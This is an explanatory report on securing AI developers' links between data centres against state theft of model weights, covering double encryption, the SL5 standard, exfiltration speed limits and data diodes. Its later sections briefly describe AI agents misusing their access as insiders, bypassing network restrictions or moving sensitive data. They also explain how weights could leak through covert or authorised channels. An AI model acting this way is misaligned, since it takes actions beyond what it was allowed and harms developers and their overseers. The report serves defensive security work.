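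Recorded traffic may be less of a concern for a developer than for a government. Weights lose much of their commercial value once better models appear, so an adversary who needs ten years to decrypt a recording may end up with an obsolete product. But that delay gives little protection if the model could help someone build a weapon, or if the recording includes customers' private data.

Two layers also leave the volume and timing of the traffic visible. Sites that train a model together exchange data in regular bursts, and the size of each burst depends on the size of the model. An observer could therefore estimate the model's size and when training began and ended. The developer can hide these patterns by filling the line with dummy traffic, which costs little on a fibre that nobody else uses.

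### The SL5 standard

The most detailed public plan for using two layers at an AI developer comes from the SL5 Task Force. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of the five levels in RAND's 2024 report. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants US developers to be able to activate this level within three to six months of deciding to do so.

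In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the group's preliminary draft, which assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that these people do not necessarily endorse all of the draft.

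Under the standard, a developer keeps its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. This network can span several sites, including offices. The main rules for its links are:

- Every link between facilities passes through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers.
- Each encryptor uses a cryptographic module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3.
- Systems with direct access to the weights sit in "weight enclaves". Each enclave stays within one facility, and no network connects two enclaves directly.
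- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media.
- Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area runs through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted.

The two-supplier rule comes directly from CSfC. Thiergart and colleagues call it the NSA's "Rule of Two" and cite the programme's customer handbook. Their version is stricter than the NSA's current rule because it makes no exception for two products from one manufacturer, but it doesn't require the suppliers to use different code or chips.

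FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and run ciphers. At Level 3, a module must identify each operator individually and erase its keys if someone opens its cover. FIPS testing is narrower than NIAP's. Most of the attacks on gateways in 2025 and 2026 used web pages, login services or management software, which may lie outside the module. A developer should therefore look for products that have passed both FIPS and NIAP testing.

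Validation can also take months. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists products that laboratories are testing. Senetas's CN Series, a family of link encryptors that Thales distributes, joined the list in September 2025 and was still on it in a copy from April 2026 or later.

The standard adopts only part of the CSfC design. It does not require separate certificate authorities or administrators for the two encryptors, so a developer could comply even if one employee held the passwords to both. This first version covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, and later versions may add separation requirements.

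Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against such a capable adversary, or whether developers need Type 1 encryptors. They describe Type 1 as the higher standard and possibly the better choice if the government cooperates.

They also ask whether any long-distance link can be secure enough, even with several validated encryptors in series. The NSA is less cautious with some Top Secret data, which it may let a CSfC system carry. One reason could be that a model is a single file. Someone who can read a fast link between data centres for two minutes could capture an entire model, while the same access to a government link would yield only two minutes of messages.

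### How fast a model can leave

A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each weight occupies one byte. A 100 Gb/s link (100 billion bits per second) moves it in 80 seconds. The times below leave out the extra bytes that encryption adds.

| Speed of the link | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 80 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours |
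| 1 Mb/s | 93 days |
| 250 kb/s | 1 year |
| 5 kb/s | 51 years |

The SL5 standard's speed limit relies on this arithmetic. If an enclave can send out only 250 kb/s, an intruder needs about a year to copy the model, even if nobody notices. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that a smaller model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to leak through hidden channels at 5 kb/s.

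The limit needs a margin because a thief can shrink the file. Rounding each weight to four bits would halve the time and still leave a usable model, though probably a slightly worse one.

A low limit also restricts legitimate use. At about four bytes per token, 250 kb/s allows roughly 7,800 tokens per second. That would be enough for a few hundred researchers reading answers, but thousands of AI agents exchanging long working notes could exceed it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining results before they leave the enclave. They acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

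Under these rules, the links with two encryptors would carry mostly code, experiments and results, but not the most sensitive weights in bulk.

### What training across sites needs

Training a model across several sites requires the same fast connections that make theft quick. In a common arrangement, each site trains on different data, calculates changes to the model's weights, and sends those changes to the other sites. If there are two sites and each set of changes is one terabyte, each site sends the other one terabyte in each exchange.

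| How often the sites exchange changes | Speed needed in each direction |
|---|---|
| Every 10 seconds | 800 Gb/s |
| Every hour | 2.2 Gb/s |
| Every day | 93 Mb/s |

One pair of 100 Gb/s encryptors at each end could easily handle hourly exchanges. Exchanges every ten seconds would need eight 100 Gb/s lines in parallel, each with four encryptors, for a total of 32. If each encryptor worked 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently, at least one would be out of service during about 276 hours of the year. The other lines could keep working, but the exchange would slow down and accelerators at both sites might have to wait. The SL5 standard lists as an open question how to provide backups for encryptors that block traffic when they fail.

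Delay is a smaller problem. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre. If each of the four encryptors on a line added 10 microseconds, together they would add 40 microseconds, the same delay as 8 more kilometres of fibre.

The standard's limits on enclaves would rule out the fastest form of joint training. A link that can deliver a terabyte of changes every ten seconds can also deliver stolen weights just as quickly. As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could exchange changes once a day on physical media.

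A courier who takes a day to deliver a case of drives holding 1,000 terabytes moves an average of 93 Gb/s, almost as much as the 100 Gb/s link. However, training methods that exchange changes only once a day may produce a worse model or need more computing. The advantage of using couriers is that an intruder who has taken over a server can't send data out with one without help from someone on site.

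Anyone who steals a drive gets a complete encrypted copy and unlimited time to attack it. The standard calls for encryption and suitable physical safeguards but does not require two layers of encryption. CSfC's Data at Rest design would fit well because the drives are switched off while they travel. The developer could send the keys separately, and the receiving site would need to check that nobody had altered the drives.

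### When the packet counter runs out

A MACsec device numbers every frame it sends, and the number forms part of the initialisation vector, which must not repeat under one key. If a vector repeated, an eavesdropper could combine the two frames to cancel out the encryption and see where their contents differ. The device therefore has to switch to a new key before it runs out of numbers, and a very fast link uses them up quickly.

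The original counter has 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion frames. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes but uses 84 bytes of the line's capacity, including the gap before the next frame. A 100 Gb/s link can carry about 149 million of these frames per second, so the counter would run out in about 29 seconds. MACsec's overhead of up to 32 bytes per frame would extend this to 40 seconds, and full-size frames of about 1,500 bytes would extend it to nine minutes.

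Changing keys every 29 seconds is possible, but any delay in agreeing on the next key would interrupt traffic. On an 800 Gb/s link, the counter could run out in less than four seconds. Newer equipment can use a 64-bit counter, which would last almost 4,000 years on the 100 Gb/s link. Each frame still carries only the last 32 bits of the counter, and the devices keep track of the rest.

With two layers of MACsec, both products need the extended counter. IPsec has a similar limit, so it offers 64-bit sequence numbers.

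### Between accelerators

Separate encryptors cannot keep up with the traffic inside a data centre. VentureBeat gives a speed of 3.6 terabytes per second for each accelerator in Nvidia's Rubin racks, twice that of the earlier Blackwell generation. Nvidia normally counts both directions in such figures, so the speed each way would be 14.4 terabits per second. One accelerator would need 144 encryptors running at 100 gigabits per second for a single layer and 288 for two. A rack of 72 accelerators would need more than 20,000 for two layers.

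The SL5 standard therefore requires the accelerators to handle the encryption. They encrypt data sent over the cables between chips, which protects it from someone who taps a cable. Data from elsewhere also arrives encrypted, and only the accelerator can decrypt it, which protects it from an intruder who controls the host server.

These protections come from the same chip maker and may share hardware, firmware and keys, so they lack the independence that two suppliers can provide. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products also do not meet the standard. For example, Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and commercial designs are not designed to resist physical attacks.

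### To staff and customers

CSfC's mobile design, which protects an official's connection from a hotel, could also protect an employee's connection from home, but the laptop is easier to attack than the encrypted connection. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers sometimes still had model weights on their laptops.

The SL5 standard does not allow staff to access the most sensitive models from home. They have to work in a secured room that belongs to the isolated network. If that room is in a distant office, their connection becomes a link between sites, with two encryptors at each end. This is far more secure, but researchers can't check a training run from home at night.

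A developer cannot ask millions of customers to install two gateways. Most connect through TLS, which already encrypts their questions and answers. Two layers would make sense for a few large customers with fixed connections, such as a government department or a bank.

An attacker who wants the model can open an account. Guo and Tomlinson describe distillation, which means collecting many of a model's answers and using them to train a cheaper imitation. This traffic is authorised, so stronger encryption would only protect the attacker's privacy. The developer has to look for suspicious patterns in accounts and queries instead.

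Some customers want to run the model on their own premises, so the developer has to send them the weights. NVIDIA describes a design in which the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights while the customer controls its own data. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved accelerators can decrypt them, then send them through an ordinary encrypted tunnel, which would give them two layers of protection in transit. After delivery, the customer has physical possession of the hardware, and only the accelerator's protections secure the weights.

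### RAND's one-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a different approach for models that only need to answer questions. It describes purpose-built facilities that protect trained models from the most advanced states. The design divides each facility into strictly separate parts and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. In a typical optical diode, one side has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver, so no software flaw can make data flow backwards.

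| | Two encrypted tunnels | Data diode |
|---|---|---|
| Hides data from someone tapping the line | Yes | No |
| Blocks traffic in one direction | No | Yes, physically |
| Stops a compromised server from sending out data | No | Only against the permitted direction |
| Supports ordinary logins and key exchanges | Yes | No, because these need replies |

A service that answers questions needs a path in and a path out, so diodes alone cannot isolate the facility. But they force each kind of message onto its own path, where a simple device can check its format and limit its speed. RAND adds formal verification, a mathematical proof that the rules for passing messages between the parts work as specified.

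Two tunnels could carry a government customer's questions across the country to the edge of the facility, and a diode could then pass them inside. The tunnels would have to end before the diode, because IPsec devices need two-way communication to agree on keys and a diode passes data in only one direction.

RAND's design is much less convenient than an ordinary data centre because it has limited connectivity, software that does not change and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says developers could build such facilities today with proven technology.

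In their talk *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) make similar choices to protect an AI data centre from a state. Their data centre has no networking, few people on site, and a service that tolerates delays. They argue that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside", which is in effect a criticism of the CSfC approach.

Their criticism is persuasive for a facility that does one job, because leaving out the gateway removes the risk of a flaw in it. But a developer's researchers change their code every day and need to move results between sites, so a design without networking would stop most of their work. Two layers are a reasonable compromise for the links between sites, provided the weights stay behind a stricter boundary.

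### Where two tunnels do nothing

Encryption protects data between the two ends of a tunnel, and most ways of stealing a model start at one end.

**An insider** can steal data without tapping a line. In the same 2025 talk, the SL5 leader recalled that an engineer had taken more than 500 documents on chip design from Google. Encrypting Google's links twice would not have prevented this. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, because the agents have access rights they can misuse. To counter insiders, the SL5 standard requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, in addition to the speed limit.

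**A compromised server** is just as serious. Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference explains that a server has to decrypt the weights and the user's data to run a model. An intruder with full control of an ordinary server can copy both from its memory. To address this threat, Anthropic is developing ways to make the weights and user data readable only inside servers that can be verified as trustworthy.

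Two tunnels may even help the intruder. Suppose a server at site A has no internet connection, but one at site B does. An intruder who controls both can send the weights from A to B as normal internal traffic and then out to the internet. The encryptors will hide the stolen file from anyone watching the link between them, so monitoring has to take place before encryption or after decryption. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that ordinary monitoring may not be feasible at the speeds of AI data centres.

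The intruder may also avoid the main link. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that weights could leave through management networks or covert channels. Many servers have a small separate processor that lets administrators restart and repair them remotely. If a supplier's support connection reaches those processors over the internet, the two encryptors on the main link do not protect against an intruder who uses that connection.

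**An authorised connection** can also carry weights out. Suppose a public service sends its customers a million tokens, or about 4 megabytes, per second. An intruder who replaced all of that output with weights could send out a terabyte in less than three days. Hiding the weights in 1 percent of the output would take about 290 days but be much harder to notice. A speed limit that works for an enclave with a few hundred users therefore cannot protect a service with millions, because the service's normal output is already large enough to hide a model.

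## Whether a private company can run the model without the NSA

A private company can copy the CSfC design, since the NSA publishes most of the rules and anyone can buy the gateways. But it cannot join the programme to protect its own secrets, because registration is reserved for government work. The NSA requires registration before a system may protect a national security system, and US law limits that term to systems that an agency, or someone acting for it, uses or operates. A developer's own training network does not qualify, however valuable its weights are.

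The developer also cannot qualify by calling its weights classified. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, limits classification to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it.

### What a copy can change

A company that copies the design can change it. For example, it could use ChaCha20 instead of AES in one layer, so that the two layers don't depend on the same cipher. ChaCha20 is well studied, many websites use it with TLS, and IPsec also supports it.

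This would leave fewer products to choose from. The SL5 standard, for example, requires encryptors with FIPS-validated modules, and ChaCha20 is not a FIPS-approved cipher. A company that wants to meet the standard and also use ChaCha20 could keep AES in its two encryptors and encrypt its most sensitive files with ChaCha20 before sending them.

Open-source software is also easier to use outside the programme. The NSA accepts an open-source component only if a sponsor takes it through evaluation and plans its updates. A private company can skip the evaluation, though it still needs someone to maintain the software.

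The NSA reviews its packages twice a year and posts drafts for comment, so a company can keep its copy current, but it cannot truthfully describe the resulting system as NSA-approved.

### When a company hosts classified work

The rules change if the company handles classified data under a government contract. The contractor's system must be assessed and authorised before it processes classified information, according to *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*, a web page of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA is the authorizing official. The contractor's buildings and staff also need clearances. A federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, has governed this work since February 2021, according to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*.

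A company normally needs a contract before it can get authorisation. Executive Gov (2024) reported that DCSA may authorise a contractor to use Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud category for Secret data, once the agency has verified that a contract requires it.

| Question | Link for the company's own secrets | Link for classified contract work |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | The company | A government authorizing official |
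| Does a CSfC system need NSA registration? | No, and it cannot get it | Yes, before use |
| Which products may it use? | Any | Those on the Components List |
| Who vets the staff? | The company | The government |
| Can its staff read the NSA's risk assessments? | No | Yes, with the right clearance and access |
| Can it use Type 1 devices instead? | No | Possibly |

Government approval covers the system that does the government's work, not the rest of the company. If a developer installs a model on an agency's classified network, the NSA's rules protect that copy. An identical copy in the developer's own data centre has only the protection the developer chooses, and someone trying to steal the weights can target whichever copy is easier to steal.

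### Which NSA functions a company can replace

| NSA function | Company's best option | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Follow a published package and buy a review of any changes | The NSA's experience with other customers' systems |
| Classified risk assessment | Do without it and write its own assessment | Knowledge of secret attacks |
| Product vetting | Choose products the NSA has already listed | The reasons for listing or removing a product |
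| Risk notices | Follow public alerts and buy private intelligence | Warnings the government keeps secret |
| Incident handling | Train its own team or hire one | A view of attacks on other users of the same product |
| Acceptance of risk by an outside authority | Do without it, or give an outside assessor some power by contract | An authority the company cannot dismiss |

**Design review** is the easiest function to copy. The NSA tests its packages and has senior experts review them independently, so a company that follows a package closely benefits from that work. The company needs a new review for anything it adds, such as several very fast lines in parallel.

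Trusted integrators have the relevant skills. One of them, the contractor Booz Allen, offers government customers help with everything from defining requirements to daily operation, according to its *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)*. An integrator could sell the same engineering to an AI developer, but its cleared staff could not share what they had read in classified assessments.

The NSA's risk assessment has no commercial equivalent. A company can list every failure it can think of, work out which layers each would defeat, and estimate how long each would go unnoticed. But it cannot tell whether a rule that seems excessive is there to stop an attack it has never heard of. The safest policy is therefore to treat the published rules as a minimum and relax one only when something at least as strict replaces it.

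A private company can get product vetting almost free, because the NSA's Components List is public. The agency updates the list every two to three weeks, and a company can check it before each purchase. The NSA also expects its own customers to assess the supply chain of every component they buy. A private company can do the same by asking who owns the manufacturer, where it builds the device and who handles the device on the way.

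**Risk notices** are harder to replace because their value depends on timing. The NSA can send its customers notices about newly discovered risks, with advice on how to reduce them. Suppose these notices let government customers close each flaw in 14 days, while a private company with the same products took 21. Each of the company's layers would be open for 1.5 times as long. If flaws appeared at random, both layers would be open at once for 2.25 times as long.

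A company has to **handle incidents** anyway, and specialist firms can help. Those firms may know about attacks on their other clients, but the NSA knows which registered systems use the same gateway. Developers could partly replace that knowledge by agreeing to warn one another.

**Accepting risk** is the hardest function to reproduce. The SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, has the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit a secure facility. An outside assessor can add an independent opinion, but the company pays for it and can usually ignore it. A contract that has the assessor notify important customers directly of a failed inspection would be a stronger arrangement.

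### The case for copying the design

A company can start at once because the rules are public. Its engineers need no clearance to read the designs, and an assessor can test the result against the NSA's compliance checklists. The Foundation for American Innovation found that developers often have to improvise controls for AI data centres without a proven basis for assurance, and the public rules help with this problem. But the public documents don't give the full reasoning behind the rules, so a company with unusual needs has less guidance.

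Purchasing is also quick, since a buyer of listed products does not have to wait for their evaluation. Setting up separate teams and guarded rooms takes longer. Thiergart and colleagues list facility construction among the tasks that developers must plan years in advance. A company with suitable buildings could probably have a link running in months, but one without them would probably save little time by buying listed products.

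Another advantage is that ordinary network engineers can run commercial gateways without learning the government's system of key custodians and controlled equipment. But they must be trustworthy, and a private employer has limited ways to check. The SL5 standard calls for interviews with the most trusted employees and their references, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough against a state. Dividing the layers between two teams helps, because a foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit someone in each.

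Finally, the company keeps its own keys. That matters to a developer whose foreign customers may not want a US intelligence agency involved in protecting their data. They have reason to be cautious, because in 2013 NIST advised against using a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG after press reports that the NSA had built a weakness into it.

A company that holds its own keys still has some reason for distrust, because it would be using algorithms and product lists that the NSA has approved. Holding the keys also means that nobody outside the company will notice if it handles them carelessly. Even so, holding its own keys is clearly better than using a device that depends on keys from the government.

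### The case against

The most serious objection to a company running the model alone is that nobody outside the company can refuse permission. CSfC's authorizing official also works inside the organization that uses the network, but needs the NSA's acknowledgement as well. A company can imitate this check by having its security chief report to the board and requiring an outside assessor to sign off before a link goes live. The board could still overrule the security chief and the assessor, but this would be better than letting the training team approve its own network.

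Commercial pressure makes this worse. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published an essay arguing that AI companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. The pressure is greatest during an outage. If a failed encryptor left 100,000 accelerators idle, at an assumed cost of $2 an hour each, the company would lose $200,000 an hour, and someone would soon suggest bypassing the encryptor by connecting the cable directly.

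Government users also have urgent work, but they need a signed deviation from the NSA before departing from a package. A company can make shortcuts harder by keeping spare encryptors at each site and locking each layer's equipment in a separate cabinet. These measures work best if they cost less than the outage. Pressure from competitors is harder to deal with, and a security requirement for every developer would help more than one company's promise.

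AI developers' networks are also large and change often, but this is a smaller obstacle than it seems. A CSfC customer has to tell the NSA about any change that breaks a package's rules, and a research network may change every day. However, the encryptors can stay the same while the servers behind them change, so the company needs to control changes only to the few addresses and services allowed to use the link, not to every machine at both sites.

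A private company would face the same attackers as governments do. In December 2026, the NSA said foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The company would defend against these services with the same commercial gateways as a government customer, but without the classified warnings.

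Two layers are still better than one against such an attacker, but the company should trust them less than a government customer would. It can keep its most valuable weights off the link and hire experts to attack the system, although commercial testers cannot copy every method a state would use. The Institute for Progress therefore proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using previously unknown flaws, physical break-ins and deception.

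The design can still be useful to a private company despite these objections. They are mostly about whether anyone will enforce the rules and spot a skilled intruder, and a company with only one layer of encryption would have the same problems.

### What the government offers in 2026

The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, where "super intelligence" is the agency's term for advanced AI. On 20 October 2026, the centre, NIST, CISA and others released ten practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate models. The announcement concerns AI agents that take serious actions their users did not intend, such as bypassing network restrictions, moving sensitive data or breaking into other systems (NSA, 2026). Encrypted links cannot stop an agent that already has access at one end, so this guidance complements them.

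The NSA encourages all organisations that use advanced AI to adopt the practices. But the free cybersecurity resources it advertises in the same announcement are for defence contractors, so a developer without defence work may not be eligible.

The agency also has a leading part in the government's voluntary programme for testing what AI models can do, which is different from inspecting the networks that hold them. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

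On 8 December, the NSA announced that it was working with AI developers against foreign spies. It did not describe the help, which could include private advice on encrypting links. The statement appeared to answer reports that the agency was considering broad restrictions on cryptography research and that developers had paused such work under pressure, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The NSA denied that it was slowing technology. Given this dispute, a company might want the agency's advice without making its security depend on the agency's approval.

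NIST's draft on AI data centres, by Guo and Tomlinson, is open to everyone but sets no rule for encrypting the links between data centres, so a developer could follow it with only one layer of encryption. The draft mentions end-to-end encryption as one protection for regulated data, and it leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to separate work.

The draft is voluntary but may not stay that way. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST guidance has become part of federal contracts. If a later version of the draft included a rule on links between sites, contracts could make that rule binding, unlike a company's own policy.

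More specific standards are in preparation. On 22 and 23 July 2026, NIST and the Pentagon's high-performance computing programme held an online workshop to gather views on security standards for AI data centres, as NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) explains. The agenda from NIST (2026) lists these talks:

- Lisa Thiergart on the SL5 standard
- Jair Aguirre of RAND on a standard for Security Level 3, two levels lower
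- Bennett Tomlinson on a government framework for AI data centre security
- Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on "AI705", which adapts the government's building rules for handling sensitive intelligence to AI data centres

No title on the agenda mentions encrypted links between sites, though speakers may have discussed them.

None of this shows which developers already encrypt their links twice. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft's dedicated fibre but not its encryption, and the developers' staff who helped with the SL5 draft did not commit their employers to following it.

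### One company with two guarded sites

Suppose a developer has two guarded sites 40 kilometres apart and leases a fibre between them. It uses the 10 Gb/s link for code, experiments and results, but keeps the most sensitive weights where they are.

IPsec inside MACsec would suit this link, because the fibre can carry Ethernet and the two protocols are unlikely to share a design error. The company would buy:

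- four MACsec encryptors from one manufacturer, two for the outer layer and a spare for each site
- four IPsec gateways from another manufacturer, two for the inner layer and a spare for each site
- a certificate authority for the inner layer
- separate administration computers for each layer
- equipment that measures the light arriving through the fibre

A private company should choose products that have passed both NIAP and FIPS testing, and ask both manufacturers which cryptographic libraries and processors their products use. Before signing, it should test the products together at full speed, because certification does not guarantee that they will work with each other.

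The outer layer can use a pre-shared key. The link has only two ends, so the company needs one key at a time, which two employees can deliver by hand. A thief who copied that key could decrypt the outer layer of any traffic recorded while it was in use, so the company should replace it every month and destroy the old one. The inner layer can use certificates and a key exchange that combines P-384 with ML-KEM. An attacker who could break both methods would still have to get through the outer layer.

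One team runs the MACsec encryptors and holds the pre-shared key. Another runs the IPsec gateways and the certificate authority. Neither team has passwords or cabinet keys for the other's layer, and the managers responsible for training have none for either layer. An auditor from outside both teams reads the logs. The gray network at each site is only a short cable between two locked cabinets, so it is easy to guard.

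Protecting the fibre itself is harder. The SL5 standard calls for alarmed conduit around enclave traffic, but the NSA sees a "strong business case" for using CSfC instead, depending on local needs. This company could reasonably install conduit inside its fences and rely on encryption for the 40 kilometres between them, because it keeps its most sensitive weights off the link.

Monitoring covers three places:

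- **The fibre.** A sudden loss of light may mean that someone has bent or cut into it, though a careful tap may be too small to notice.
- **The gray cable.** It should carry only key-exchange messages and encrypted packets between the two inner gateways. Anything else sets off an alarm.
- **The red network.** The company measures how much each server sends before encryption hides the details.

This link could carry a one-terabyte file in 13 minutes, so an alarm that someone reads the next morning would come too late to save it. The company therefore needs an automatic limit. If the sites normally exchange 200 gigabytes a day in each direction, it could cap each direction at 300. An intruder who used only the spare 100 gigabytes would need ten days to send a terabyte. Using the full 300 would take a little over three days, but the normal work of both sites would stop and people would notice.

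Inspection starts when the equipment arrives. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware. A company could buy one extra device of each type and have a laboratory take it apart for comparison. Once a year, an outside assessor should then try to break the system under several conditions:

1. With access to the fibre, can the assessor read or change any traffic?
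2. With full control of an outer encryptor, can the assessor reach anything on the inner gateway except its key-exchange service?
3. With one administrator's passwords, can the assessor turn off both layers?
4. With a stolen but revoked certificate, can the assessor still connect?
5. With control of a server, can the assessor send more than the daily limit?

The assessor also needs documents to compare with the real system. The company can use the list in the NSA's registration requirements, which includes network diagrams, a description of how the system operates, rules for issuing certificates, a plan for keeping the system running, and test results. The board should approve the link for one year at a time, and the approval should lapse if the company does not fix a serious finding by an agreed date.

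Adding a third site would require a new review. If traffic from site A to site C used one set of tunnels to site B and another from B to C, B's gateways would decrypt it on the way, and an intruder there could read it. Direct inner tunnels between A and C would prevent this, even if the fibre still ran through B.

If the company later won a classified contract, it would need clearances, a government authorizing official and NSA registration before it could send the government's data over this link. It would also have to replace ChaCha20 or any unlisted product it had chosen, and prepare the devices again in an area secured for classified work. Buying listed products and keeping good records from the start would make the change easier, but the company would still need approval.
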